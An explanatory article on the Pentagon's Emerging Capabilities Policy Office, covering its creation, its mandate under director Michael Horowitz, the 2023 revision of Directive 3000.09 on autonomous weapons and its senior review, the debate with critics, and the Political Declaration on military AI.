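# The Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, Its Mandate and Its Later Mergers

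## What was the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, and why was it created?

The Emerging Capabilities Policy Office was a small office within the US Secretary of Defense's civilian policy staff. It dealt with military technologies that were new or changing quickly: artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy (machines that carry out tasks without a human operating them), hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight), directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and biotechnology. It was a separate office from late 2021 until July 2023, when the Pentagon merged it with a neighboring office.

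### Its place in the Pentagon

The Secretary of Defense works through a large civilian staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and six under secretaries run much of it. One is responsible for research and engineering, another for buying and maintaining equipment. Three more handle money, personnel and intelligence. The sixth is the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, whose staff goes by the name OSD Policy. This official is the Secretary's principal adviser on the making of national security and defense policy, according to the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), a directory that the department's historians keep. (An executive order of September 2025 let the department use "Department of War" as a second name, hence the historians' letterhead.)

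Assistant secretaries serve below the Under Secretary, and each covers a region of the world or a subject such as space. Deputy assistant secretaries rank below them, and each heads a main office. For example, on a staff list that the Department of Defense published after the merger, the assistant secretary for special operations had separate deputies for irregular warfare, counternarcotics and special operations programs.

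The emerging capabilities office belonged to the Assistant Secretary for Strategy, Plans, and Capabilities. The Deputy Secretary of Defense created that post in January 2015 to advise on defense strategy, military planning, budgeting and force development (deciding what forces and weapons the military should have in future years and directing money toward them). The post also took over policy on nuclear weapons and missile defense. Hypersonic missiles, for example, involve nearly all of these areas, so an office for new technology fit better there than among the regional desks.

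OSD Policy works on policy questions about weapons, but it doesn't run laboratories, sign weapons contracts or command troops. If the Navy wants a laser to shoot down drones, for example, researchers make it work, the Navy buys it under rules from the acquisition chief, and sailors under a regional commander fire it. OSD Policy considers whether the defense strategy calls for the laser, whether the Secretary should tell the services to budget for it, what limits to put on its use, what to share with allies, and how a rival such as China might react.

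The office answers these questions mostly through written documents. Probably the most forceful is the Defense Planning Guidance, the Secretary's classified annual instruction telling the military services what to put in their future budgets. The Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, a web page on the merged office, says the staff draft the guidance each year and get the Secretary's approval. They then check whether the services comply and press for changes to the President's budget in line with the guidance. The office wants more AI in the future military but has no money of its own to spend on it, so it needs a way to influence the budget cycle.

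Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was the office's first director. Inside Defense reported in May 2022 that he answered to Mara Karlin, the assistant secretary. Karlin answered to Colin Kahl, who was Under Secretary for Policy from April 2021 to July 2023. On paper, only two officials stood between Horowitz and the Secretary, which is few for a bureaucracy of that size. But his title was director, and he became a deputy assistant secretary only with the merger.

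### Late 2021 or 2022?

A Pentagon spokesperson said that Kahl launched the office in late 2021. No founding memorandum or charter appears to be public, so the date rests on the spokesperson's statement and the exact day is unknown. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon set up in the same months to spread AI and data tools through the department, is much better documented. The Deputy Secretary ordered the creation of its top post in a memorandum of December 8, 2021, effective February 1, 2022, and the historians' directory gives June 1, 2022 as the day the office became fully operational. Its chief reports to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. An office inside the policy staff ranks lower, and an under secretary can presumably create one by reassigning existing staff.

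If the office began in late 2021, Karlin was not doing the assistant secretary's daily work at the time. According to the Office of the Secretary of War, she was filling in as Kahl's deputy from August 23, 2021 to February 14, 2022, while Melissa Dalton performed the assistant secretary's duties. The familiar reporting chain from Horowitz to Karlin to Kahl describes the office from the spring of 2022.

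Penn's leaders told the faculty on March 22, 2022 that Horowitz was leaving, and he started at the Pentagon on April 6, according to *Perry World House director takes leave of absence* (Mitovich, 2022), an article in the student newspaper. The next day, Perry World House, the Penn institute he had directed, announced that he would lead a "newly-created" office (Perry World House, 2022), which suggests that the office already existed. The Pentagon's news service introduced the office to the public on May 27 in *Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to Speed Policy Considerations of New Technologies* (Garamone, 2022). Public accounts don't show who, if anyone, worked there between the launch and Horowitz's arrival.

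Late 2021 is a better date for the office's founding than the usual 2022, unless a document emerges that contradicts it. The office had no public face before Horowitz. Reporters learned of it in May 2022, when he spoke at Nexus 22, a symposium in Washington, and they called it new. Later accounts treated his hiring as the founding. When he returned to Penn, Perry World House (2024) wrote that he had joined the department in 2022 "to create" the office. Horowitz (2024) said in *Perry World House Q&A* that he entered the Pentagon as director of the "newly formed" office, which is compatible with a launch some months earlier.

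### The reasons the Pentagon gave in 2022

In 2022, officials presented Kahl's new office as a way to help policy keep pace with technology. According to Garamone's article, efforts to speed things up had usually gone into developing technology or getting it to troops, while policy sometimes lagged. Horowitz added that technology and strategy could be developed separately, with too little communication between the two efforts, and that the office could help bring them together.

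Slow policymaking and the separation between engineers and strategists are related problems, but they need different remedies. More staff and a firm deadline may be enough to speed up policy. Separation is harder to fix, because each side can do its own work promptly and still produce a bad result. Engineers may finish a weapon that no war plan uses, and strategists may count on a weapon that is ten years away. The remedy is someone who sits in both sets of meetings, and Horowitz stressed this job. Inside Defense reported that he told the audience at Nexus 22 that AI and autonomous systems had to appear in the Pentagon's policy and not just in "the technical parts of the department."

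Some independent evidence supports the charge that policy lagged. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dated from 2012, and by May 2022 its language had barely changed despite repeated calls for updates, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). Research money was not obviously short. The Pentagon had just requested $130.1 billion for research, development and testing in fiscal 2023, its largest such request ever, according to Breaking Defense's *'Responsible speed'* (2022). In the same report, Horowitz conceded that senior leaders had called for faster adoption in the past and that budgets had only sometimes followed. A policy office might hope to narrow the gap between what leaders say they want and what the budget pays for, if it had a say in the planning guidance.

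From the first public statements about it, the office was meant to speed up the adoption of emerging technology and to promote its responsible use. In 2022 Horowitz called this "responsible speed," meaning that the department should think through ethics and strategic stability (whether a new weapon makes war between major powers more likely) without letting that slow it down. Two years later he again described the office's purpose as faster adoption together with good governance and norms of responsible behavior. These aims may not always be compatible, since an extra review takes time.

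All of this comes from the office's director or the Pentagon's press operation. No critic or outside auditor seems to have examined at the time whether the department needed a new office or just a clearer assignment for an existing one.

### Who had done the work before

OSD Policy had been responsible for autonomy for about nine years when Kahl set up the new office in 2021. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original Directive 3000.09, carries the Under Secretary for Policy's mark on its first page. Paul Scharre, later director of studies at the think tank CNAS (2023), led the working group that drafted it.

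In the years just before the launch, force development staff seem to have handled this work. The Naval Postgraduate School advertised a talk on US policy toward autonomous weapons by Shawn Steene of OSD Policy, whose title was "Senior Force Developer for Emerging Technologies." The announcement is undated, but the talk most likely came before Horowitz's time, because the school's speaker list for the same meeting includes an official from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon folded into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. Articles of War's *Shawn Steene* lists Steene, a career civil servant in the Secretary's office since 2000, as a senior policy advisor for emerging capabilities, a different title for work on the same subject.

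Horowitz had a similar background. He was a fellow in OSD Policy in 2013, and *Michael C. Horowitz*, his official Department of War biography, lists force development as his work there. One civil servant's title and one fellowship are weak evidence of how the whole staff divided its work, and other people may have handled hypersonics or biotechnology elsewhere.

They do fit Horowitz's later explanation. In *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, he said Kahl had created the office to "bring together" work that the policy staff was already doing on AI and autonomy, directed energy, biotechnology and hypersonics. On that account, Kahl put scattered work under one director and gave it a name, which was a more modest step than founding a new function, but a useful one. A subject with its own director has someone to argue for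 it in budget discussions. Outsiders also knew whom to ask. When the department was rewriting the directive, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* named Horowitz as the official responsible for it.

### The 2022 strategy as a motive

In 2023 the Pentagon gave another reason for the office, saying it was consistent with the 2022 National Defense Strategy, the department's main statement of which threats the military should prepare for and how. That strategy put China first and was based on three ideas, which the Pentagon called integrated deterrence, campaigning and building enduring advantages.

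The strategy came too late to have caused the office's creation. Kahl launched the office months before the Pentagon sent the classified version of the strategy to Congress on March 28, 2022, and the Pentagon didn't publish an unclassified version until October 27. Horowitz started only nine days after the classified version went to Congress, and Penn had already told its faculty that he was going.

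A weaker version of the claim could still be true. The strategy reached Congress in March, so it must have been in draft the previous autumn, and the assistant secretary who received the new office was responsible for advising on defense strategy. Kahl and his staff could easily have known what the strategy would require and begun to organize for it. But the explanations from 2022 don't include this account. In May of that year, Breaking Defense reported, Horowitz said that emerging capabilities could help promote the strategy's pillars. That describes what the office would support but tells us little about why Kahl set it up. When asked about his original role in January 2024, Horowitz said Kahl created the office because he wanted a stronger policy voice in speeding up adoption, and did not mention the strategy.

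The link to the 2022 strategy became explicit after the merger. In a briefing on the merged office, OSD Policy described its mission as finding and promoting emerging capabilities that connect the strategy to defense planning and the budget. I think the office was set up for practical reasons and the strategy later provided a good description of its work. The office's work was consistent with the strategy, but that consistency should not be treated as the reason the office was created.

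### Pressure for speed

Horowitz told Garamone that many people, whom he did not name, had raised concerns over the years about the department's slowness. Officials made specific complaints in 2022. Mike Brown, the outgoing head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, wanted program managers to have incentives to move quickly rather than to avoid risk. Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a House subcommittee that failure in an established weapons program could end a career, which made everyone plan too cautiously.

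Both, however, were Pentagon officials speaking months after the launch. Congress was pressing too. At a hearing on April 6, 2022, the day Horowitz started work, the chair of a Senate Armed Services Committee subcommittee asked how the department was using its resources to win the technological competition with China, and named AI, autonomy and hypersonics among the important fields. This is good evidence of the political climate in which the office began its work, but not of what motivated Kahl in 2021.

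The nearest thing to contemporary evidence of why the office was created is what else the department was doing that autumn. In October 2021 the Secretary set up a program for rapid experiments with promising prototypes, which the Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Fact Sheet* (2024) describes as a way to bridge the gap between prototype and usable weapon. The order for the new AI chief followed in December. Kahl's office was created in the same few months, when the Pentagon's leaders were setting up new bodies for several stages of developing and fielding technology, and it gave the policy staff a body of their own.

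## What was the office charged with, and who worked there?

The office had no public charter, so the best record of its duties is what its director, Michael Horowitz, told reporters in May 2022, a few weeks into the job. He gave the fullest list to Garamone, saying his staff would bring new technologies into defense strategy, the planning guidance and the budget review, and study how those technologies might affect relations between major powers. They would also coordinate with allies, manage policy for weapons that need extra scrutiny, and advise the Under Secretary on any other new capability that needed guidance. *Office of Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, a 2024 set of slides by Krishnan Aiyer, lists much the same duties and adds work with other government agencies, but it describes the larger, merged office.

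In 2022 Horowitz named AI, autonomous systems, hypersonics and directed energy. His list at the CSIS event in January 2024 also included biotechnology, which does not appear in Garamone's article or in Inside Defense's report from the office's first months. He ended the later list with "etc.," so it was probably never exhaustive.

In public, Horowitz spoke mostly about AI and autonomy. AI was an awkward fit for an office concerned with weapons. The Pentagon can count and buy hypersonic missiles, whereas Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine. He told the CSIS audience that many military uses of AI are back-office work, such as gathering files for Army promotion boards.

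### Strategy, planning guidance and the budget

A new technology has to go through several planning and budget steps before the military gets it in quantity. The defense strategy sets priorities, and the services draw up spending plans based on the priorities in the Defense Planning Guidance. Officials from across the Pentagon then argue over changes in the program and budget review before the President's budget goes to Congress. If the strategy favors robotic boats but the guidance omits them, the Navy has little reason to take money from a destroyer to pay for them.

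Horowitz's office was supposed to prevent such omissions. Inside Defense reported that he hoped to see results in the fiscal 2024 budget cycle, the first his staff could realistically influence. He wanted the department to be "smarter" about investing in AI and autonomous systems, not just to spend more on them.

But Horowitz explained at CSIS that the Force Development Office led this work for the policy staff. That office remained separate from his until July 2023, so his staff had to persuade it to take up a technology, and it then had to persuade the rest of the Pentagon. This was probably the most serious limit on Horowitz's office, since its first duty was to get new technology into plans and budgets. The guidance is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of it his office shaped.

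### Strategic stability

A weapon can weaken strategic stability and make war, including nuclear war, more likely even when nobody wants to fight. For instance, a very fast missile may leave a leader only minutes to decide whether an attack is under way.

Horowitz told Garamone that the office had to ask how autonomous systems, hypersonics and directed energy would affect stability. He also warned against studying a new technology alone, because combining it with an existing capability often shifts the balance. He gave no example, but a plausible one is software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images. The software can't destroy anything by itself, but if a country paired it with accurate missiles it already owned, a rival could fear for its nuclear forces and fire them early. Aiyer later said this work aimed to reduce the risk of "inadvertent conflict and arms races."

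The Pentagon settled one such question in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) quotes the review's commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Horowitz had defended the commitment at CSIS and invited other nuclear powers to match it, but he didn't claim that his office wrote it.

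### Allies, other agencies and weapons that need extra scrutiny

Horowitz described the work with other countries as "emerging technology diplomacy," and Inside Defense reported that his office aimed to lead it for the Secretary's staff. Much of this diplomacy consisted of getting other governments to adopt principles like the Pentagon's own. In a June 2023 talk reported in Clark's *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*, Horowitz said that NATO's ethical principles for AI were very similar to the department's and that this was no accident. NATO had adopted those principles in October 2021, before Horowitz arrived, so they were a precedent for the office's work. The office's own main effort was the Political Declaration, a set of norms for military AI that it promoted with the State Department.

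In Washington, Horowitz dealt with the State Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. He told The Daily Pennsylvanian that both were close partners (*Perry World House Director Michael Horowitz to serve in new Department of Defense role*, 2023). A policy office is well suited to such contacts because diplomats need someone who can speak for the whole Pentagon, not just one service or laboratory.

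The office's duty to manage policy on weapons that need extra scrutiny mainly concerned autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons, and requests for review go to the Under Secretary for Policy, "attention to the Director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office." The directive is a binding rule that names the office, and the office's other duties don't seem to have had one. The director only received the requests, and the Under Secretary and other top officials decided on them.

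The last duty was to advise the Under Secretary on other capabilities "where additional policy guidance is necessary." This open-ended wording let the office take up a new technology without a change to its mandate.

### "Responsible speed"

At the Nexus 22 symposium in May 2022, Horowitz said his office's top priority was integrating new technology more effectively. He added that "the responsibility part of that is really important," and for AI he emphasized safety and testing, Inside Defense reported. He was still calling for "responsible speed" in 2025.

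His first attempt to reconcile the two aims relied mostly on determination, which can't by itself shorten a six-month test. Breaking Defense reported him saying that attention to ethics and stability would make the country stronger, and that the department still had to go faster.

In January 2024 he made a better argument, telling the CSIS audience that a weapon that isn't safe and predictable "doesn't work" and that no commander would want a system on the battlefield that they couldn't trust. On this view testing is part of adoption, because a drone that the Army buys quickly hasn't been adopted if it sits in a warehouse because soldiers don't trust it.

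Horowitz also argued that clear rules save time. Some people in the Pentagon believed that Directive 3000.09 banned autonomous weapons, which it never did. He wrote in 2025 that such misreadings were holding the department back because people feared nonexistent bureaucratic limits. If he was right, officials could speed up adoption by explaining the policy better, without removing any safeguards.

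These arguments work well for reliability but less well for strategic stability. A hypersonic missile that performs perfectly may still leave a rival too little time to think, and more testing won't change that. The Pentagon may then have to choose between fielding the weapon and holding it back. Horowitz doesn't seem to have publicly described any case in which his office advised holding a weapon back.

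Reviews also take time, even when they are worthwhile. At CSIS, Horowitz called the senior review "a huge bureaucratic lift," since several of the department's highest officials must approve a weapon twice. In 2025 he described the reviews as a simple checklist that put no undue burden on the services. Both descriptions could be accurate if the criteria are easy to meet but the signatures are hard to collect. The Department of Defense allows the Deputy Secretary to waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which suggests that the review can cause delays.

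Under the same directive, minimizing failures means that the services must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." They do not have to seek the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The department therefore accepted a trade-off between safety and military usefulness, even if the phrase "responsible speed" made it sound avoidable.

### What the office left to others

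The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office did the most similar work. Gregory Allen, who hosted the CSIS event and had worked on AI in the Pentagon, asked Horowitz how the two offices differed, since both produced things called strategy or policy. Horowitz answered that the AI office was in charge of speeding up AI adoption across the department, including by bringing together what the services were doing separately, while Policy led on what the AI was for, whether it fit the National Defense Strategy, and how it related to the work of the rest of the government.

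Suppose the Army and the Navy are both building software to predict when engines will need repair. The AI office would help them share data and tools. Policy would have the stronger claim to lead in deciding whether the department should spend its next dollar on engine repair or on software for tracking Chinese ships, because that is a question of strategy.

In practice the division was less clear, and Horowitz said the two offices worked side by side on many issues. The AI office had recently released an AI strategy for the whole department, and under Directive 3000.09 it makes policy on how to define and test requirements for AI. Horowitz was speaking in 2024, after the merger, and the arrangement may have been less settled in 2022, when both offices were new.

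The research and acquisition offices had more distinct jobs. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering leads technology development, prototyping and experiments, according to the Department of Defense. Under the 2023 directive, a military service designs and tests an autonomous weapon, the research chief oversees the testing standards, and the AI office issues guidance on testing the AI. The acquisition chief shares in the decision to field the weapon. The Under Secretary for Policy oversees the policy, issues guidance on applying it, and approves the department's position on sales abroad.

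The way the Pentagon assigned the work suggests that the emerging capabilities office bought nothing and ran no programs, though no public document seems to state this outright. Horowitz's staff could draft policy, argue in meetings and go to the Under Secretary for support.

### The director and his staff

The office worked by persuasion, so it depended heavily on its leader, Horowitz. He had taught at Penn since 2007, according to his CV, and had run Perry World House since 2019, at first as interim director. His 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, introduced the idea of "adoption capacity," a military's ability to put new technologies and tactics into use, which was in effect the problem the Pentagon hired him to work on.

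He had also written about the dangers, so his earlier research covered both parts of "responsible speed." His 2019 article "When Speed Kills" covered autonomous weapons, deterrence and stability, and in 2021 he and Paul Scharre wrote about measures to reduce the risks of military AI.

He had already held a fellowship at the Pentagon in 2013, which covered budget cuts, the choice of weapons and drone policy, The Daily Pennsylvanian reported. The newspaper mistakenly placed the fellowship in the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which didn't exist until eight years later.

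The CV also lists him as a consultant to OSD Policy from 2014 to 2017 and again from 2018 to 2022, so he was advising Kahl's staff in some capacity when Kahl launched the office in late 2021. Whether he helped design it is unknown. On December 1, 2021, he and Lauren Kahn, then a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, published an article giving "two cheers" for another Pentagon reform, the plan to create the AI chief's post. The Deputy Secretary ordered the post's creation a week later.

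Much less is known about who worked for Horowitz. No headcount or budget for the office has turned up. It was presumably small, because its head ranked below a deputy assistant secretary and the press named only Horowitz at its launch. Nyne, a website of career profiles, lists a special assistant to the director, but the profile is unofficial and nothing else confirms it.

Shawn Steene, the civil servant who had worked on autonomous weapons for OSD Policy, is the most likely other member. His later title, senior policy advisor for emerging capabilities, fits this, but he could equally have received it after the merger. CSET's *Lauren Kahn* shows that the merged office also borrowed Kahn from Georgetown University under a federal staff-loan agreement. Such loans let an office add specialists without creating permanent posts, but there is no evidence that Horowitz used them before July 2023.

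## What did the office do about autonomous weapons?

The office's best-documented work was rewriting Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version on November 21, 2012, and a department rule requires officials to update, reissue or cancel each directive within ten years. Horowitz started in April 2022, so he had about seven months to meet the deadline. Someone in OSD Policy would probably have had to do the work even if Kahl had never created the office.

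### The rewrite

Horowitz brought up autonomous weapons at Nexus 22 on May 17, 2022, but did not suggest any changes, according to Air Force Times (2022). A week later, he told Breaking Defense that his staff's instinct was that the basic approach "remains sound" (*Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon*, 2022). He planned to ask the military services, the Joint Staff and the new AI office for their views.

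About a month after the symposium, he named two starting points for updating the 2012 policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update*. The first was an almost clerical fix to the review process, which relied on an under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, a post the Pentagon had since split in two. The second was AI. The 2012 policy predated the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, and it was unclear how those principles applied to autonomous weapons.

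Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new version, which took effect on January 25, 2023, two months after the original's tenth anniversary. The public record doesn't show who wrote which passages. Horowitz told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, compared the new text with the one his own working group had drafted and mostly agreed. He found the essence of the review process largely unchanged, but he also found substantive changes, including a new limit on where a weapon may operate and wider exemptions for defensive weapons.

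### Two misunderstandings

Horowitz told the CSIS audience in January 2024 that the revision was mostly a matter of good governance, because people had misread the old directive. Outsiders thought the Pentagon was "maybe building killer robots in the basement," while some officials inside the department thought the directive banned autonomous weapons.

Gregory Allen had collected examples of the second mistake for CSIS in 2022. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for anti-drone weapons, said that department policy required a human in the decision to fire. Two months later General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal attacks on people. The policy contained no such requirement. Pelini's mistake was especially serious because the directive allowed some of the defenses he dealt with and exempted them from extra review.

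A clearer text could correct both mistakes. But learning that the policy allows autonomous weapons would reassure program managers and confirm a fear for campaigners.

### How the senior review works

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets on their own once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

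Certain autonomous weapons need the senior review in addition to the usual testing and legal checks. Before formal development, the stage after early research and prototypes, three officials must approve the weapon: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In 2012, the Chairman and two under secretaries decided at both stages.

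At the first stage the weapon may exist only as a design and some early prototypes, so the reviewers mostly examine designs and plans. The Department of Defense lists seven things for them to verify:

1. The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.
2. The weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator.
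3. The design and the planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.
4. Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity keep failures and their consequences to a minimum.
5. Plans exist for realistic tests, including tests against what an enemy might do.
6. If the weapon uses AI, plans exist to follow the department's AI principles.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

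The seven checks before fielding address many of the same issues but require results. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that programmers can correct unwanted behavior quickly. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch the weapon's functions on and off. Someone must monitor for changes that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished a full review. The new version has 14 checks across the two stages, up from 11 in the 2012 version.

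The limit on area is new, and Scharre concluded from it that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the reviewers approved. Allen had worried in 2022 that a weapon might have to repeat the reviews each time its machine-learning model was retrained. The new wording seems to exempt routine updates, though someone still has to judge which updates are routine.

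### Exemptions and the waiver

Four categories of weapon don't need the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment.
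4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

The third exemption was new in 2023. The second became wider, because a defensive weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects. The directive does not apply at all to some systems, including cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones.

The 2023 rewrite kept the Deputy Secretary's waiver for urgent cases but changed its terms. Under the 2012 text, the two under secretaries "and" the Chairman could request a waiver. The new text has "or," which Scharre reads as letting any one of the reviewing officials request it. In a less-noticed change, the 2023 waiver clause omits the 2012 exception that prevented the legal review from being waived. A separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, so the practical effect may be small.

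### Where the office came in

Paragraph 4.1 of the directive made the office's director the contact for review requests. This fixed a gap in the old directive, which Scharre explained had described a review without making clear how to start one or whom to ask whether a weapon needed it.

The 2023 version also created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to help. The Under Secretary for Policy supervises the group and picks its chair. Its members represent the under secretaries for policy, research and acquisition, as well as the general counsel, the AI office and the director of operational testing. Three Joint Staff directorates and the Chairman's legal counsel also have representatives.

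The group has no power to approve or reject a weapon. When a service asks, it advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems might come up. It also helps prepare material for the reviewers, or "put the paper package together," as Horowitz put it in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. Its advice could still matter a great deal, because a program manager who hears that no review is necessary is unlikely to request one.

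To keep weapons from bypassing review, the directive requires the acquisition chief to make programs document any claim to an exemption. Scharre compared this to adding a box that officials must check during the buying process.

### A drone and a ship's gun

Suppose the Army wants an armed drone that searches an area for one model of enemy tank and destroys any it finds. Under the directive's definitions, a model of tank is only a type of target, so the drone itself selects the targets and is an autonomous weapon. It would be semi-autonomous if an operator had picked out a particular column of tanks and the drone only homed in on it. Because the drone is lethal and isn't defending anything, no exemption applies.

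The Army would send its request to the Under Secretary for Policy before formal development. With three approvals, it could build and test the drone, because tests and exercises don't count as fielding. It would then need the second set of approvals before giving the drone to combat units. If the Army later retrained the drone to hunt patrol boats, the new targets would probably require both reviews again.

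Now suppose the Navy puts a gun on a crewed destroyer to shoot down incoming missiles. The missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to select each one, so the gun picks its own targets while a sailor watches and can stop it. This gun is also an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it doesn't need senior review because it is supervised, fires only at equipment, and protects a crewed ship from a sudden attack. The Navy would use the ordinary approval process. If the gun had a mode for selecting people as targets, it would lose the exemption.

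### Has any weapon gone through the review?

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" up to that point. In May 2022, when the review had existed for almost ten years, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, FedScoop reported.

Allen took the empty record as evidence of how demanding the review was, but there are other possible explanations. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no program had the mix of autonomy and lethality that triggers a review, or any that did had received a waiver. Horowitz pointed out in the same report that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, and the most advanced programs were still experimental. Officers who thought the policy was a ban wouldn't have applied either.

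After the reissue, officials stopped answering the question. At a briefing for campaign groups on January 30, 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Horowitz gave reporters a similar answer that summer, but said conversations about different systems were always going on.

The best public sign of a change came in August 2023, when an unnamed Pentagon expert on autonomy said that the department had started the review process and that the details were "not unclassified," according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The remark could mean that a weapon had entered review, or only that the new process was in place. No public document seems to name a weapon that has passed or failed.

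The department was still largely silent when a June 2026 presidential order gave it 90 days to revise the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That silence fits poorly with the department's promise to be "a transparent global leader" on such policies, made in its January 2023 press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The rules are public, but outsiders can't check how officials apply them.

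### What Congress now requires

A 2023 law requires the Secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. A law for fiscal 2025 added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress also wrote the rule on reporting waivers into law, as section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Within 30 days of any waiver, the Secretary must give the committees the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The rule also covers any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by issuing a new policy. Notices must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex,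 but the section doesn't require anyone to publish them.

### "It's not a policy of self-restraint"

Critics mainly object that the directive forbids no weapon. Human Rights Watch wants bans on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive lets the Pentagon build either kind if senior officials approve, and the Deputy Secretary can waive that requirement. "It's not a policy of self-restraint," Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense.

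Horowitz agreed about the facts, telling reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." He defended it at CSIS a year later, saying that the review adds scrutiny to a system that already requires testing and compliance with the laws of war. He also argued that an unsafe weapon is useless to the military.

That is a reasonable answer to someone who fears malfunctions, but it doesn't address the moral objection, which more testing can't resolve. Human Rights Watch would want to ban a drone that operated without meaningful human control even if it identified enemy soldiers correctly every time and killed them lawfully.

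Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, worried about the wording of the directive's new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. He told Breaking Defense that a robot dog carrying supplies could have an automatic cannon for self-defense, and that if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without any senior approval. The tanks count as equipment even though they have crews inside. The exemption omits the condition that the attack be sudden or massed, which makes his worry more plausible.

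Human Rights Watch noted that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The group also objected that a new definition of "unintended engagement" might exclude harm to civilians from damage to infrastructure. This objection looks weaker because the definition expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light." Horowitz wanted officials to stop imagining limits that didn't exist. He and his critics largely agreed that the rewrite would make autonomous weapons easier to develop, but differed over whether that was good.

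### The Political Declaration

The office's main diplomatic project was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is a statement of good practice that governments can endorse, not a treaty. Horowitz called it a collaboration across the government, so his office's share of the work is hard to isolate. The State Department issued the declaration on November 9, 2023, four months after the merger, and the merged office continued the work.

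Governments that endorse the declaration commit to following international humanitarian law and testing their systems appropriately, among other measures. Horowitz told CSIS that Pentagon policy sets out these sorts of good-governance mechanisms in more detail. The declaration is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers military AI in general, not only weapons.

It also gave the United States an alternative to a treaty. By early 2023, more than 70 countries wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States opposed negotiating new law, and its 2021 proposal for a voluntary code of conduct had won little support.

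The declaration did better, with 51 states, including the United States, endorsing it by January 9, 2024. Horowitz was pleased that they weren't only the usual allies. But governments that already agreed with Washington had little to lose by signing, and Russia and China had not endorsed it, so it put no new pressure on the two militaries that most worried the Pentagon.

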